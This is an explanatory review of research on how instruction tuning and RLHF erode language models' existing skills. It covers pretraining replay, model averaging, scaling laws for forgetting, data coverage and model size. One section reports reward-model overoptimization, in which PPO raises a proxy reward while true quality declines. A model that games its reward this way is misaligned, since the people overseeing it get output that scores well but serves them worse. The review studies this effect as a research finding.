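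The two versions may not have shared a learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. At the two smaller sizes, plain PPO broke down at rates above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶. PPO-ptx was less sensitive, and OpenAI chose the final models by human ratings. High rates generally make forgetting worse, although *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that replay lets a model train at a high rate without the usual damage. Any difference in rates probably doesn't exaggerate the benefit of replay, because plain PPO was more likely to have the lower rate, which should have reduced its forgetting.

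OpenAI had mixed 10% original text into the supervised training that came before both versions, but plain PPO still lost many points. Any protection this gave did not last, so the original text seems to be needed during reinforcement learning.

None of this shows that more feedback would have failed. Restoring the original data can reduce the loss of skills even if its absence didn't cause that loss. OpenAI never ran plain PPO with ten times as many prompts, or with a set that included thousands of reading and translation tasks. Such a set might have protected those skills too, because the reward would then have depended on them. If so, "the original data is missing" and "the feedback is too narrow" would describe the same problem, which is that nothing in the tuning exercises the skills that decay.

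Replay brings back the original text and the objective of predicting the next token, and it also adds a large amount of training. The InstructGPT experiments don't show which of these changes helps. Different text with the same objective might have helped nearly as much.

Because replay prevented the loss, its success doesn't show whether PPO without replay destroyed the skill or only made it harder to bring out.

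### Replay against model averaging

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that mixing in original training data has become the most widely adopted defense against forgetting. But one of the few direct comparisons in an RLHF setting favored a method that uses none of that data. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, using OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data is public. They first tuned the model to follow instructions, then applied RLHF with a public dataset about helpful and harmless responses.

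Lin and colleagues mainly used *rejection sampling fine-tuning* rather than PPO. In each round, the model generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, then trained on the response to each prompt that the reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, scores in reading comprehension and translation kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. The researchers measured these losses relative to the instruction-tuned model, so they don't include any decline that instruction tuning had already caused.

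The method that did best was *model averaging*. If $\theta_0$ stands for the parameters before RLHF and $\theta$ for those after it, the averaged model has the parameters

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. There is no further training. Changing $\alpha$ traces out a range of compromises between reward and benchmark scores, and these were better than nearly all of those from early stopping, penalties on parameter changes and several other methods. Lin and colleagues also tried KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 with PPO. Larger penalties reduced the forgetting somewhat, but averaging again gave the better trade-off.

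The replay experiments mixed in between a quarter and four times as much original text as RLHF data. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. Results were similarly uneven in InstructGPT, where replay fully protected performance on few-shot SQuADv2 but left a gap in translation.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the replayed sample was too small to cover every ability. The RLHF data came to 400 million tokens, and the largest replayed sample was four times that, or 1.6 billion of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens. That is about 0.13%, although the paper gives 0.01% in one place and 0.03% in another. By the estimate above, InstructGPT replayed a share about ten times as large.

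The success of averaging the RLHF model's parameters with the old ones, $\theta_0$, weakens the claim that a model needs its original text to keep its skills. But it doesn't rule out that the damage comes from no longer training on that text, because $\theta_0$ is a product of pretraining, and averaging restores some of what the model learned from the text. Averaging is also done after tuning, so it reverses losses rather than preventing them. Its gains don't show that the RLHF model still had the skill, since the old parameters could have supplied it.

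The trade-off between reward and old skills varies across the network's layers. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the lowest 8 of the 26 layers, the reward and the benchmark scores both improved. They think the lowest layers perform functions that all tasks share, such as representing words.

They then let the mixing ratio differ between groups of layers and applied the method to Zephyr-7B-β, a tuned version of Mistral-7B. Its reading score rose from 37.47 to 38.93, its translation score from 36.55 to 37.23, and its win rate against GPT-4, as judged by GPT-4, from 8.10% to 9.32%. These gains are modest, and the 7B tests did not include replay, so the evidence that averaging beats replay comes from one 3B model.

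### How little original text is enough

OpenAI replayed eight passages for every response, but far less may be enough when the new training is also next-token prediction. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues at Apple ran 1,500 tuning experiments for *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025). They pretrained models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then tuned them on one of 12 kinds of text, such as computer code, emails or mathematics problems. The tuning sets had between 300,000 and 30 million tokens. Pretraining text made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the tuning mix.

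They defined forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on original text, and found that this formula predicts the loss after tuning with an average error of about 0.5%:

$$L = L_0 + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

$L_0$ is the loss before tuning, $D$ the number of distinct tuning tokens, $N$ the number of parameters and $p$ the share of original text in the mix. The other letters are positive constants that depend on the kind of text. ($\beta$ and $\alpha$ here are unrelated to the KL penalty and to averaging.) In the formula, replay multiplies $N$ by $1+Bp$, so it has the same effect as a larger model. For code, $B$ is about 1,500, so a mix with 1% original text reduces forgetting as much as making the model 16 times larger would.

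For 3 million tokens of code, for example, and leaving aside the constant $E$, the formula predicts that the loss on original text rises by about 0.26 in the 41M model without replay and by 0.05 with 1% replay. For the 1.27B model, it predicts rises of 0.033 and 0.006. Replaying 1% therefore removes about 82% of the rise at both sizes. But the 41M model forgets much more without replay, so it would need about 5% replay to match the 1.27B model at 0.1%.

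According to the fitted constants, 1% replay removes about 96% of this forgetting for mathematics problems but only about half for Wikipedia, which resembles the original training data more closely. The constant $E$, about 0.05, remains in every case. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the tuning's learning rate, which is higher than the rate at the end of pretraining and so undoes some of the benefit of lowering the rate at that stage.

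In this formula, forgetting increases with the amount of tuning data. Bethune and colleagues measured forgetting at the point in each run where the model best predicted held-out text of the kind it was being tuned on. With more data, the model reaches that point later and has longer to drift. Tuning on ten times as much code roughly doubles the predicted forgetting. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of tuning data causes the losses, but it only covers adding more text of the same kind, and a broader set could behave differently.

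The 1% figure probably doesn't apply to InstructGPT. The largest model in the Apple experiments is less than a hundredth the size of the largest GPT-3, and none of the Apple models trained on a reward. InstructGPT trained on four original passages per episode, so 80% of its training examples were original text, but its loss on that text still often rose.

Bethune and colleagues' results also seem to conflict with Lin and colleagues' on how much original text is needed, but the two groups measured different things. In one of Bethune and colleagues' runs at Apple, a model had read only about 600,000 original tokens by its best point, and these largely protected it from forgetting. Lin and colleagues replayed up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their model still got worse at translation. Bethune and colleagues tracked the average loss on original text, which can stay almost flat while a rare skill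 gets much worse. A small random sample could protect that average while containing hardly any translation.

### What replay costs

Replay pulls the model towards its old behavior, and OpenAI found that raising $\gamma$ lowered the reward on held-out prompts. But the labelers' quality ratings barely changed with $\gamma$, so some of the lost reward was probably for features that people didn't value. In human preferences, the only sign of harm was that PPO-ptx did a little worse at the larger model sizes on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

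Replay can even help with the new task when data for it is scarce. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) tuned 150M-parameter models on a small amount of text from a target domain. Mixing in generic text helped as much as having up to 1.87 times as much target data. With 8B models, replay raised success at navigating websites by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. When Bethune and colleagues tuned on a small set of emails, a little original text improved predictions of new emails, but too much made them worse. They explain that the original text keeps the model from memorizing the small set. A shortage of tuning data and the absence of original text may therefore not be separate causes, because replay can partly make up for the shortage. However, neither group optimized a reward from human preferences.

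The more serious objection is that the original text also contains examples of the behavior OpenAI wanted to train away. Ouyang and colleagues concede that replay may make some undesirable behavior more likely. Their results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether a model repeats common myths, support this. The models were given six sample questions and answers before each question, and the table shows the percentage of their answers that an automatic grader judged both true and informative.

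| Model size | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of PPO's gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 19.3% | 52.4% | 28.5% | 72% |
| 6B | 18.6% | 57.4% | 46.4% | 28% |
| 175B | 25.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% | 13% |

The smallest model lost most of the gains from PPO, while the largest lost little. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic grader overstated those gains, so the actual losses may be smaller. But human graders also found the 1.3B PPO-ptx model slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

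The result for the largest model depends on the prompt. When OpenAI added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, 94% of the 175B PPO model's answers were true, compared with 61% for PPO-ptx and 44% for GPT-3. With that instruction but no sample questions, 49% of PPO-ptx's answers were both true and informative, compared with 38% of PPO's.

Replay had less effect on toxic language. Without any instruction, the largest models' continuations had average toxicity scores of 0.231 for GPT-3, 0.228 for PPO and 0.234 for PPO-ptx. Ouyang and colleagues suggest filtering toxic passages out of the replayed text or adding synthetic instructions to it. Filtering for toxicity would not remove ordinary misconceptions, because people usually state them politely.

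## The case for too little or too narrow feedback data

The success of replay doesn't rule out a shortage of feedback as a cause of the losses. GPT-3 can translate, count, summarize and write code, and OpenAI's 13,000 demonstrations and 33,000 ranked prompts cover only a small part of that range. Many settings of the parameters would fit those examples about equally well. Some of these settings ruin reading comprehension, and nothing in the feedback excludes them. On this view, the tuned model overfits, learning OpenAI's examples at the expense of whatever they leave out. More feedback, or more varied feedback, would exclude more of the harmful settings.

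The coverage is certainly thin. If 2.6% of the customers' prompts in the reward-model data ask for an answer from a supplied text, that is roughly 700 prompts. Training the reward model on the task also doesn't seem to be enough. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* mentions that OpenAI started the reward model from a 6B GPT-3 already tuned on several public datasets, including DROP and QuAC. Plain PPO still lowered the tuned model's scores on both. If coverage matters, it probably matters in the prompts used to train the tuned model itself.

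The format of those prompts may matter too. Many of the labelers' SFT prompts included worked examples, so they resembled few-shot tests, whereas PPO used only customers' prompts. With few-shot prompts, the largest SFT model lost nothing on DROP and gained 3.4 points on QuAC, while the PPO model lost 7.5 points on DROP and 9.4 on QuAC. But this explanation doesn't fit translation, where the SFT model lost more with worked examples than without them.

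### Overfitting to demonstrations and rankings

The SFT model's outputs kept improving even after it began to overfit. OpenAI chose the final SFT models by reward-model score, which predicted human preferences better than validation loss (the model's error on demonstrations it hadn't seen). Zhou, Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in *LIMA* (2023) when they tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples. As training went on, the model got worse at predicting held-out answers, but ChatGPT gave the tuned model's own answers higher grades.

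The two measures can diverge because validation loss depends on the probability the model gives to the exact wording of each validation answer. Suppose people begin half their answers one way and half another, and both openings are fine. A model that gives each opening a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69 on that choice. A model that gives one opening 99% and the other 1% has an average loss of 2.31, even though all its answers begin acceptably. So a rising loss can mean that the model has settled on one style, which reduces variety but not necessarily skill.

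Repetition may still have damaged old skills, but the benchmark scores can't settle this, because OpenAI's supervised run with fewer passes also included replay.

Overfitting was more harmful in the reward model. Its validation loss clearly got worse with several passes over the rankings, whereas changing the learning rate by as much as 50% made little difference. OpenAI therefore could not make up for having too few rankings by repeating them, and stopped after one pass, which is only about 520 updates at 64 prompts per batch.

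Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models had learned the tastes of particular people by dividing the labelers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4 ± 0.4% of the choices made by the training groups and 69.6 ± 0.9% of those made by the held-out group. The drop of about 3 points suggests that the models mostly learned preferences that the labelers shared.

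An accuracy of 69.6% sounds poor, but even a perfect reward model could not reach 100%, because labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The highest possible accuracy depends on how they disagree. If a labeler picks the better output with the same probability $p$ in every comparison, two labelers agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.73$$

which gives $p\approx 0.84$. A perfect reward model would then predict 84% of choices. If labelers instead always agree on some comparisons and choose at random on the rest, the limit is 73%. The reward model therefore had somewhere between 3 and 14 points left to gain on new labelers, and more rankings might have helped considerably or hardly at all.

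### A million academic examples

OpenAI did try much more tuning data, though of a different kind. FLAN and T0 are collections of public language-processing datasets, such as question answering and classification, with a written instruction for each task. OpenAI tuned the 175B GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection, without repeating any, and kept the version that its reward model scored highest. Labelers then compared the outputs with those of the SFT model on customers' prompts. The table gives the size of each run, with update counts calculated from the batch sizes.

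| Tuning data | Distinct examples | Examples including repeats | Updates | Preferred to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT demonstrations | 12,725 | 203,600 | 25,450 | – |
| FLAN | 896,000 | 896,000 | 14,000 | 29.8% |
| T0 | 896,000 | 896,000 | 7,000 | 26.8% |

FLAN and T0 provided 70 times as many distinct examples as the demonstrations, but the models trained on them were only about as good as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt. More examples of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the FLAN model's reward stopped rising after about 400,000 examples.

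Ouyang and colleagues give two explanations. First, public datasets favor tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, compared with 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming. Second, it is hard for these datasets to match the variety of real users' requests.

The comparison is strong evidence that the kind of data can matter more than the amount, but it doesn't isolate the effect of variety. The demonstrations also resembled the test prompts more closely, and the same team of labelers wrote them and judged the results. A small dataset in the right style might therefore do better even if it weren't more varied.

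It also leaves the benchmark losses unexplained, because the paper gives no SQuADv2, DROP or translation scores for the FLAN and T0 models. Training on academic question answering may well have protected the reading skills that PPO damaged. Both kinds of data are narrow, since customers' prompts cover little of what reading tests measure and academic datasets cover little of what customers ask for, such as stories. Ouyang and colleagues suggest combining the two for the broadest instruction-following model.

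### A thousand chosen examples

LIMA took the opposite approach, using very few, carefully selected examples. Zhou and colleagues took 750 of their 1,000 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit and wrote most of the rest themselves. They wanted varied prompts with answers in one consistent style. They proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a model.

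Human judges rated LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and at least as good as those of OpenAI's PPO-trained text-davinci-003 in 65%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of tuning, because OpenAI's models started from different base models. Comparing LIMA with a 65B LLaMA tuned on the Alpaca dataset is fairer, and the judges tended to prefer LIMA even though that dataset has 52,000 automatically generated examples.

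LIMA's dataset looks small mainly because Zhou and colleagues measure it in examples rather than tokens. Its answers average nearly 700 tokens and total about 685,000, slightly more than the roughly 620,000 in all of InstructGPT's demonstrations. A thousand long answers may teach a style as well as 13,000 short ones, but that would not mean InstructGPT had plenty of data.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a 7B LLaMA model on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade its answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, which have more varied prompts, gave better results than training on 2,000 wikiHow examples, whose prompts all ask how to do something. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the grade by about half a point, but using up to 16 times as many filtered examples made no clear difference. The effect of variety is the least certain of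 these results because the two websites also differ in other ways. For example, the wikiHow answers in the main LIMA dataset are more than three times as long as the Stack Exchange answers.

The clearest evidence that coverage matters is that adding a few examples of a missing kind helped more than adding thousands of a familiar kind. LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no conversations. The model could still hold one, but it failed in 15 of 42 turns. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and tuned the base model again, it failed in 1 of 46, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. In another test, adding six examples with formatting requirements enabled the model to write a structured marketing plan, although none of the examples was a marketing plan.

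InstructGPT also learned behavior that its feedback hardly covered. It could answer questions about computer code, and when asked in French for a story about a time-traveling frog, it wrote one in French. It responded to a similar request in Swedish with a story in English. The largest InstructGPT also failed when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, offering several theories. OpenAI attributes this failure to how few training prompts contained a false assumption.

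Style is easier to teach this way than skill. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared LIMA's 1,000 examples with 1,000 examples from a single task, either school mathematics or multi-step reasoning questions. The task-specific examples led to much better scores on those tasks. So a general set large enough to produce a good assistant may still be too narrow to get the best performance on mathematics.

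### More imitation data or a larger base model

If the only problem were too little feedback, collecting far more of it should help. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training models to imitate ChatGPT's answers, a cheap substitute for human demonstrations. They used base models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters and between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of imitation data. The largest dataset was more than 200 times the length of InstructGPT's demonstrations.

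Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but adding more training data soon stopped raising the ratings. More data still made the models' style more like ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time. This rose to 50% after training on 20 million tokens and 81% after 150 million. But scores on tests of knowledge and coding stayed flat or fell. Using a larger base model, by contrast, improved both the ratings and the test scores.

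Gudibande and colleagues also compared broad data with targeted data. The broad set was tens of thousands of conversations and answers that people had collected from ChatGPT. The targeted set was 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated to resemble Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. These are the scores on that test.

| Base model | No tuning | Broad imitation data | Targeted imitation data |
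|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The smaller, targeted set raised the Natural Questions score at both sizes, and the broad set lowered it. This is consistent with the claim that narrow coverage causes regressions and that a model keeps the abilities its tuning data exercises, but some of the 7-point loss and the 5-point gain could come from answer length rather than knowledge. Natural Questions requires an exact match with a short answer, and the targeted examples taught the model to answer in a few words, while the broad set taught it to write like a chatbot.

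Gudibande and colleagues attribute the losses to the mismatch between conversational data and the benchmarks, and leave open whether mixing in pretraining text would prevent the losses. Because they trained on each dataset only once, a larger dataset also meant more updates, so the losses could have come from either the added data or the added updates.

### More data for the reward model

Feedback reaches PPO only through the reward model. If that model was trained on too few rankings, PPO can raise its score with responses that people wouldn't actually prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect using OpenAI's InstructGPT prompts and demonstrations. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6B reward model to label pairs of responses instead. They trained smaller reward models on those labels,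 then used PPO to train a language model on a smaller reward model's scores.

The 6B model's score, which they call the *gold* score, first rises during PPO and later falls. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the tuned model and its starting point, the gold score follows

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1$. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets PPO change the model further before the true quality falls. With larger reward models, $\alpha$ stayed about the same and $\beta$ shrank.

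More data also led to better gold scores and less exploitation of the reward model's errors. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, they all improved with more data. The rankings for InstructGPT contained at least 200,000 comparisons before OpenAI dropped ties, so its reward model was probably trained on far more than this minimum. The two numbers aren't quite equivalent, because comparisons from one ranking overlap and human labels are noisy, whereas the 6B model always labeled a given pair the same way.

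Gao and colleagues then tested whether small datasets failed only because the reward model received too few updates. They trained one reward model for four passes over a dataset and another for a single pass over four times as much data, so both received the same number of updates. Four passes over the smaller dataset gave the same gold score as one pass, while the larger dataset improved it substantially. The improvement therefore came from the additional distinct data, not from the extra updates.

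*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found no equally neat formula for the amount of data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still describes this as a gap in the research. This makes it hard to calculate how much InstructGPT would have gained from, say, 330,000 ranked prompts.

The choice between more prompts and more labels per prompt is better understood, at least in mathematics. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on solutions to 11,000 questions. A total of about 55,000 solutions could be 5 for every question or 40 for an eighth of the questions. For a given total, spreading the solutions over more questions consistently gave better results. OpenAI had collected 4 to 9 outputs for each prompt because ranking several at once was faster. The mathematics results suggest that spreading the same number of outputs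 over more prompts would have produced a better reward model, though it would have taken labelers longer.

None of these experiments measured reading comprehension or translation. With a better reward model, more of PPO's gains should be real, but PPO may still weaken skills that its prompts don't require.

### More prompts for reinforcement learning

Hou and colleagues also trained their model on over 200,000 prompts in mathematics, code and general conversation, far more than OpenAI had used. Reward rose steadily throughout training, but scores on mathematics and coding tests improved quickly at the start and then hardly changed. This suggests that the extra prompts mainly helped the model get higher scores from the reward model.

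*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also found that adding prompts can make results worse. It tested a method for selecting prompts before PPO begins. Raising the share of newly collected data from 10% to 20% or 50% noticeably lowered overall performance. The paper attributes this to a scarcity of good training prompts, which means a larger set contains more poor ones. This is still a shortage of data, but collecting more prompts without regard to quality wouldn't solve it.

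### Forgetting grows with training steps

A larger dataset usually means longer training. With $n$ examples, $E$ passes and batches of size $B$, the number of updates is

$$S=\frac{nE}{B}$$

OpenAI trained its largest SFT model on 12,725 demonstrations for 16 passes in batches of 8, which took 25,450 updates. With ten times as many demonstrations, 16 passes would have taken 254,500 updates. Keeping the original number of updates would have meant stopping after 1.6 passes. An experiment that only enlarges the dataset therefore can't separate the effect of the new examples from that of the additional updates.

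Forgetting tends to increase with the number of fine-tuning updates. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on instructions and, separately, on recent news. He used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. He measured forgetting by how well the tuned model predicted the words the original model would have chosen in Wikipedia articles. Forgetting grew as a power of the number of updates, plus a constant.

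The better a model learned the new text, the further its predictions moved from the old ones, whatever the size of the added matrices. A straight line relating this forgetting to the loss on the tuning data accounted for 94.5% of the variation for instructions and 97.4% for news. Kalajdzievski concludes that stopping training early doesn't avoid forgetting, because it gives up the learning as well.

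This result counts against the view that more feedback would cure the regressions. More demonstrations may teach a model to follow instructions better, but the same training could also make it forget more. Bethune and colleagues also found that forgetting increases with the amount of tuning text when the text is all of one kind. However, both results come from training models to imitate text, not from PPO.

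Kalajdzievski's measure counts any change in the model's predictions, including harmless ones. After 200 updates on instruction data, the model gave the same answers as before only 67.2% of the time on ARC, a set of science questions, but its accuracy fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%. Many of the changed answers must have corrected a mistake or replaced one wrong answer with another. The training runs also lasted only 260 updates and started from a model that Meta had already tuned for conversation.

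Every update in those runs used new examples, so data and training length increased together, as they did in most of the other studies.

| Study | What increased | Number of updates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Demonstrations, up to 16 times | Increased with data | No clear change in helpfulness |
| Gudibande and colleagues | Imitation text, up to 150M tokens | Increased with data | Ratings leveled off; some test scores fell |
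| Kalajdzievski | Instructions or news | Increased with data | More forgetting |
| Hou and colleagues | Prompts for reinforcement learning | Increased with data | Early gains, then little change |
| Gao and colleagues | Comparisons for the reward model, 4 times | Fixed in a control | Better gold scores |
| Hou and colleagues | Responses per prompt, from 1 to 16 | Fixed | Gains on reasoning tests, soon slowing |

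OpenAI's 512,000-episode run lengthened training without adding data. It lowered the DROP and SQuADv2 scores, and OpenAI did not find the extra episodes helpful. Extra updates can therefore weaken a model's existing skills without improving the behavior the feedback is supposed to teach.

Hou and colleagues came closest to testing the opposite case, more data with the same number of updates, when they varied the number of responses per prompt. They enlarged each batch in proportion to the number of responses to keep the number of updates fixed. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the supervised model scored 71.4%. After PPO with a 32B reward model, it scored 70.4% with 4 responses per prompt and 69.4% with 16. With a 9B reward model, the scores were 71.0% and 71.1%. More data per update did not reliably preserve the model's knowledge, but the differences are small. The extra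 data also consisted of more responses to the same prompts, so it did not broaden the range of tasks the model trained on.

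## The case for the model itself

More feedback did not reliably protect old skills, and LIMA became a good assistant after only a thousand examples. The differences between a base model and its tuned version may therefore depend less on the feedback than on the base model itself. A small model may lack the capacity to hold both old and new skills. Long pretraining may leave a model fragile, so that later training damages it more. Or the base model may already be able to follow instructions, so that tuning only makes this its default behavior. The first two possibilities would explain why tuned models lose abilities, while the third would explain only why they seem to gain the ability to follow instructions.

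### Room for old and new skills

The capacity argument comes from the Google paper behind FLAN, one of the dataset collections that OpenAI compared with its own demonstrations. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on about 40 tasks, then tested them on kinds of task left out of the tuning, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Tuning substantially improved the two largest models on these unseen tasks but made the three smaller ones worse. Wei and colleagues suggest, only as a possible explanation, that 40 tasks may fill a small model's entire capacity, while a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

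A follow-up, *The Flan Collection* (2023), casts doubt on this explanation. It tuned five sizes of Google's T5 model on up to about 1,800 tasks, and all but the smallest kept improving on unseen tasks as the number of tuning tasks grew. The second smallest, T5-Base, has only about 250 million parameters, yet the results suggest that even this many tasks may not have exhausted its capacity. If so, 40 tasks are unlikely to have filled a model with 8 billion. But T5 has a different architecture from the FLAN models, and a model can improve with more tasks and still do worse than its untuned version.

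Tuning may have hurt the small FLAN models because they received far more training for their size. Wei and colleagues tuned for 30,000 updates of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens. If they did this at every size, the smallest model received 0.6 tokens per parameter and the largest received 0.002.

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) presents evidence that the ratio of tuning text to parameters matters. In Pythia, a series of open models, forgetting fell from 3.1 nats at 160 million parameters to 0.10 nats at 12 billion. (A rise of 0.69 nats in a model's loss halves the probability it typically gives to the correct token.) The large models had seen much less tuning text per parameter, and the paper reports that forgetting reappears when they are given more. Results from InstructGPT's supervised stage are consistent with this. OpenAI used the same demonstrations at every size, and the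 smallest model, which therefore saw the most text per parameter, lost the most on SQuADv2.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found a similar split by size in models from the AI company Anthropic. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models of up to 52 billion parameters and averaged their scores on seven benchmarks. The smaller models' scores fell sharply, an effect the paper calls severe "alignment taxes". The 13B and 52B models beat their base versions with zero-shot prompts and matched them with few-shot prompts. An earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), had also found that modest alignment interventions did not compromise the performance of large models.

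Bai and colleagues expect that part of the explanation is that larger models forget less. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) describes one proposed mechanism, in which a larger network's internal representations overlap less, so changing one disturbs the others less. This mechanism is separate from any limit on how much a network can store. But *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) cites evidence that the advantage of size appears only in pretrained models and that longer training can remove it.

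Anthropic's result looks like the opposite of OpenAI's result with plain PPO, in which the 175B model lost the most. The choice of tests may explain much of the conflict. Five of Anthropic's seven benchmarks are multiple choice, and the largest InstructGPT model lost little on such tests. Anthropic's large models beat their base versions on every benchmark except TriviaQA, a trivia test that normally requires a written answer.

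The reward models also differed in size. OpenAI used a 6B reward model to score its 175B model, whereas Anthropic trained reward models of up to 52B. To test how far such scores can be trusted, Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on each half of their data, ran RLHF against one, and checked the results with the other. Larger reward models proved more robust. The 175B InstructGPT model may therefore have lost more because its reward model was relatively small, not because large models are more fragile. The amount of tuning text per parameter can't explain its losses, since all three sizes trained for the same number of episodes.

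### Forgetting that seems to grow with size

The other main evidence that larger models lose more comes from Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They took BLOOMZ, a family of models already tuned on many tasks, and trained the models further on five tasks in sequence, from simplifying text to writing headlines. They tested the models' general knowledge with MMLU and their reading with RACE, a set of school comprehension exams. Overall, larger models forgot more. Luo and colleagues suggest this may be because larger models start from higher scores.

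MMLU and RACE questions have four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. The smallest BLOOMZ started at 27.19% on MMLU, so it could lose only about two points before it was doing no better than guessing. The table shows what share of its score each model had lost after the fifth task, and what share of the part above 25%.

| Model size | MMLU: share of score lost | MMLU: share above chance lost | RACE: share of score lost | RACE: share above chance lost |
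|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 12% | 153% | 26% | 81% |
| 1.7B | 15% | 113% | 29% | 71% |
| 3B | 19% | 114% | 35% | 73% |
| 7.1B | 23% | 92% | 32% | 66% |

Figures above 100% mean the model ended slightly below chance. After correcting for guessing, the largest model kept the most on both tests. The reasoning tests have different numbers of options, with an average chance level of about 37%, and the same correction leaves no clear trend in their results. So Luo and colleagues' results don't show that larger models forget a greater share of what they know.

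Other evidence counts against a strict capacity limit. Replay preserved both sets of skills in OpenAI's 1.3B model, at least on few-shot SQuADv2. If the model had no room for both, no change in the training method could have preserved them.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) tuned four base models of about 1 billion parameters at several learning rates and compared versions that fit the tuning data equally well. The versions trained at lower rates did better on six tests of general ability. A shortage of parameters can't explain the difference, because the versions were the same size and had learned the new data to the same degree.

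Making a model larger doesn't remove the trade-off between old and new skills either. In the supervised tuning experiments of *RL's Razor* (2025), larger models started with better general abilities, but models of every size reached high accuracy on a set of science questions only by losing a substantial part of those abilities. A larger model may lose less for a given amount of training and still have much the same trade-off.

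### Longer pretraining and fragile models

Two models of nearly the same size can also respond very differently to the same tuning tasks. Luo and colleagues trained both Meta's LLaMA 7B and BLOOM 7.1B, the base model for BLOOMZ, on their five tasks. LLaMA lost 33% of its RACE score, and BLOOM lost 18%. The two runs used different learning-rate schedules, but the gap suggests that a model's history matters. Harmon and colleagues cite Haque (2025), who similarly found that some models degraded sharply while others barely changed, depending on their architecture and pretraining quality.

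Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, studied how the length of pretraining affects fine-tuning. They used OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters whose developers had saved copies throughout pretraining. They tuned these copies on public conversation data, using the learning rate that performed best on the tuning task for each copy, and averaged the results of three runs.

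A copy of OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion before tuning, but worse afterward. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, an automatically judged test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC science questions. Overall, it fell to the level of a copy pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this *catastrophic overtraining*. They observed it in OLMo-1B beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, but not in a 7B OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion.

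They explain it by *progressive sensitivity*, meaning that the longer a model has trained, the more the same change to its weights harms it. To test this, they pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise did more damage to the web-text predictions of models that had pretrained longer. At first, the benefits of extra pretraining outweighed this growing sensitivity, but eventually further pretraining made the models with added noise worse overall.

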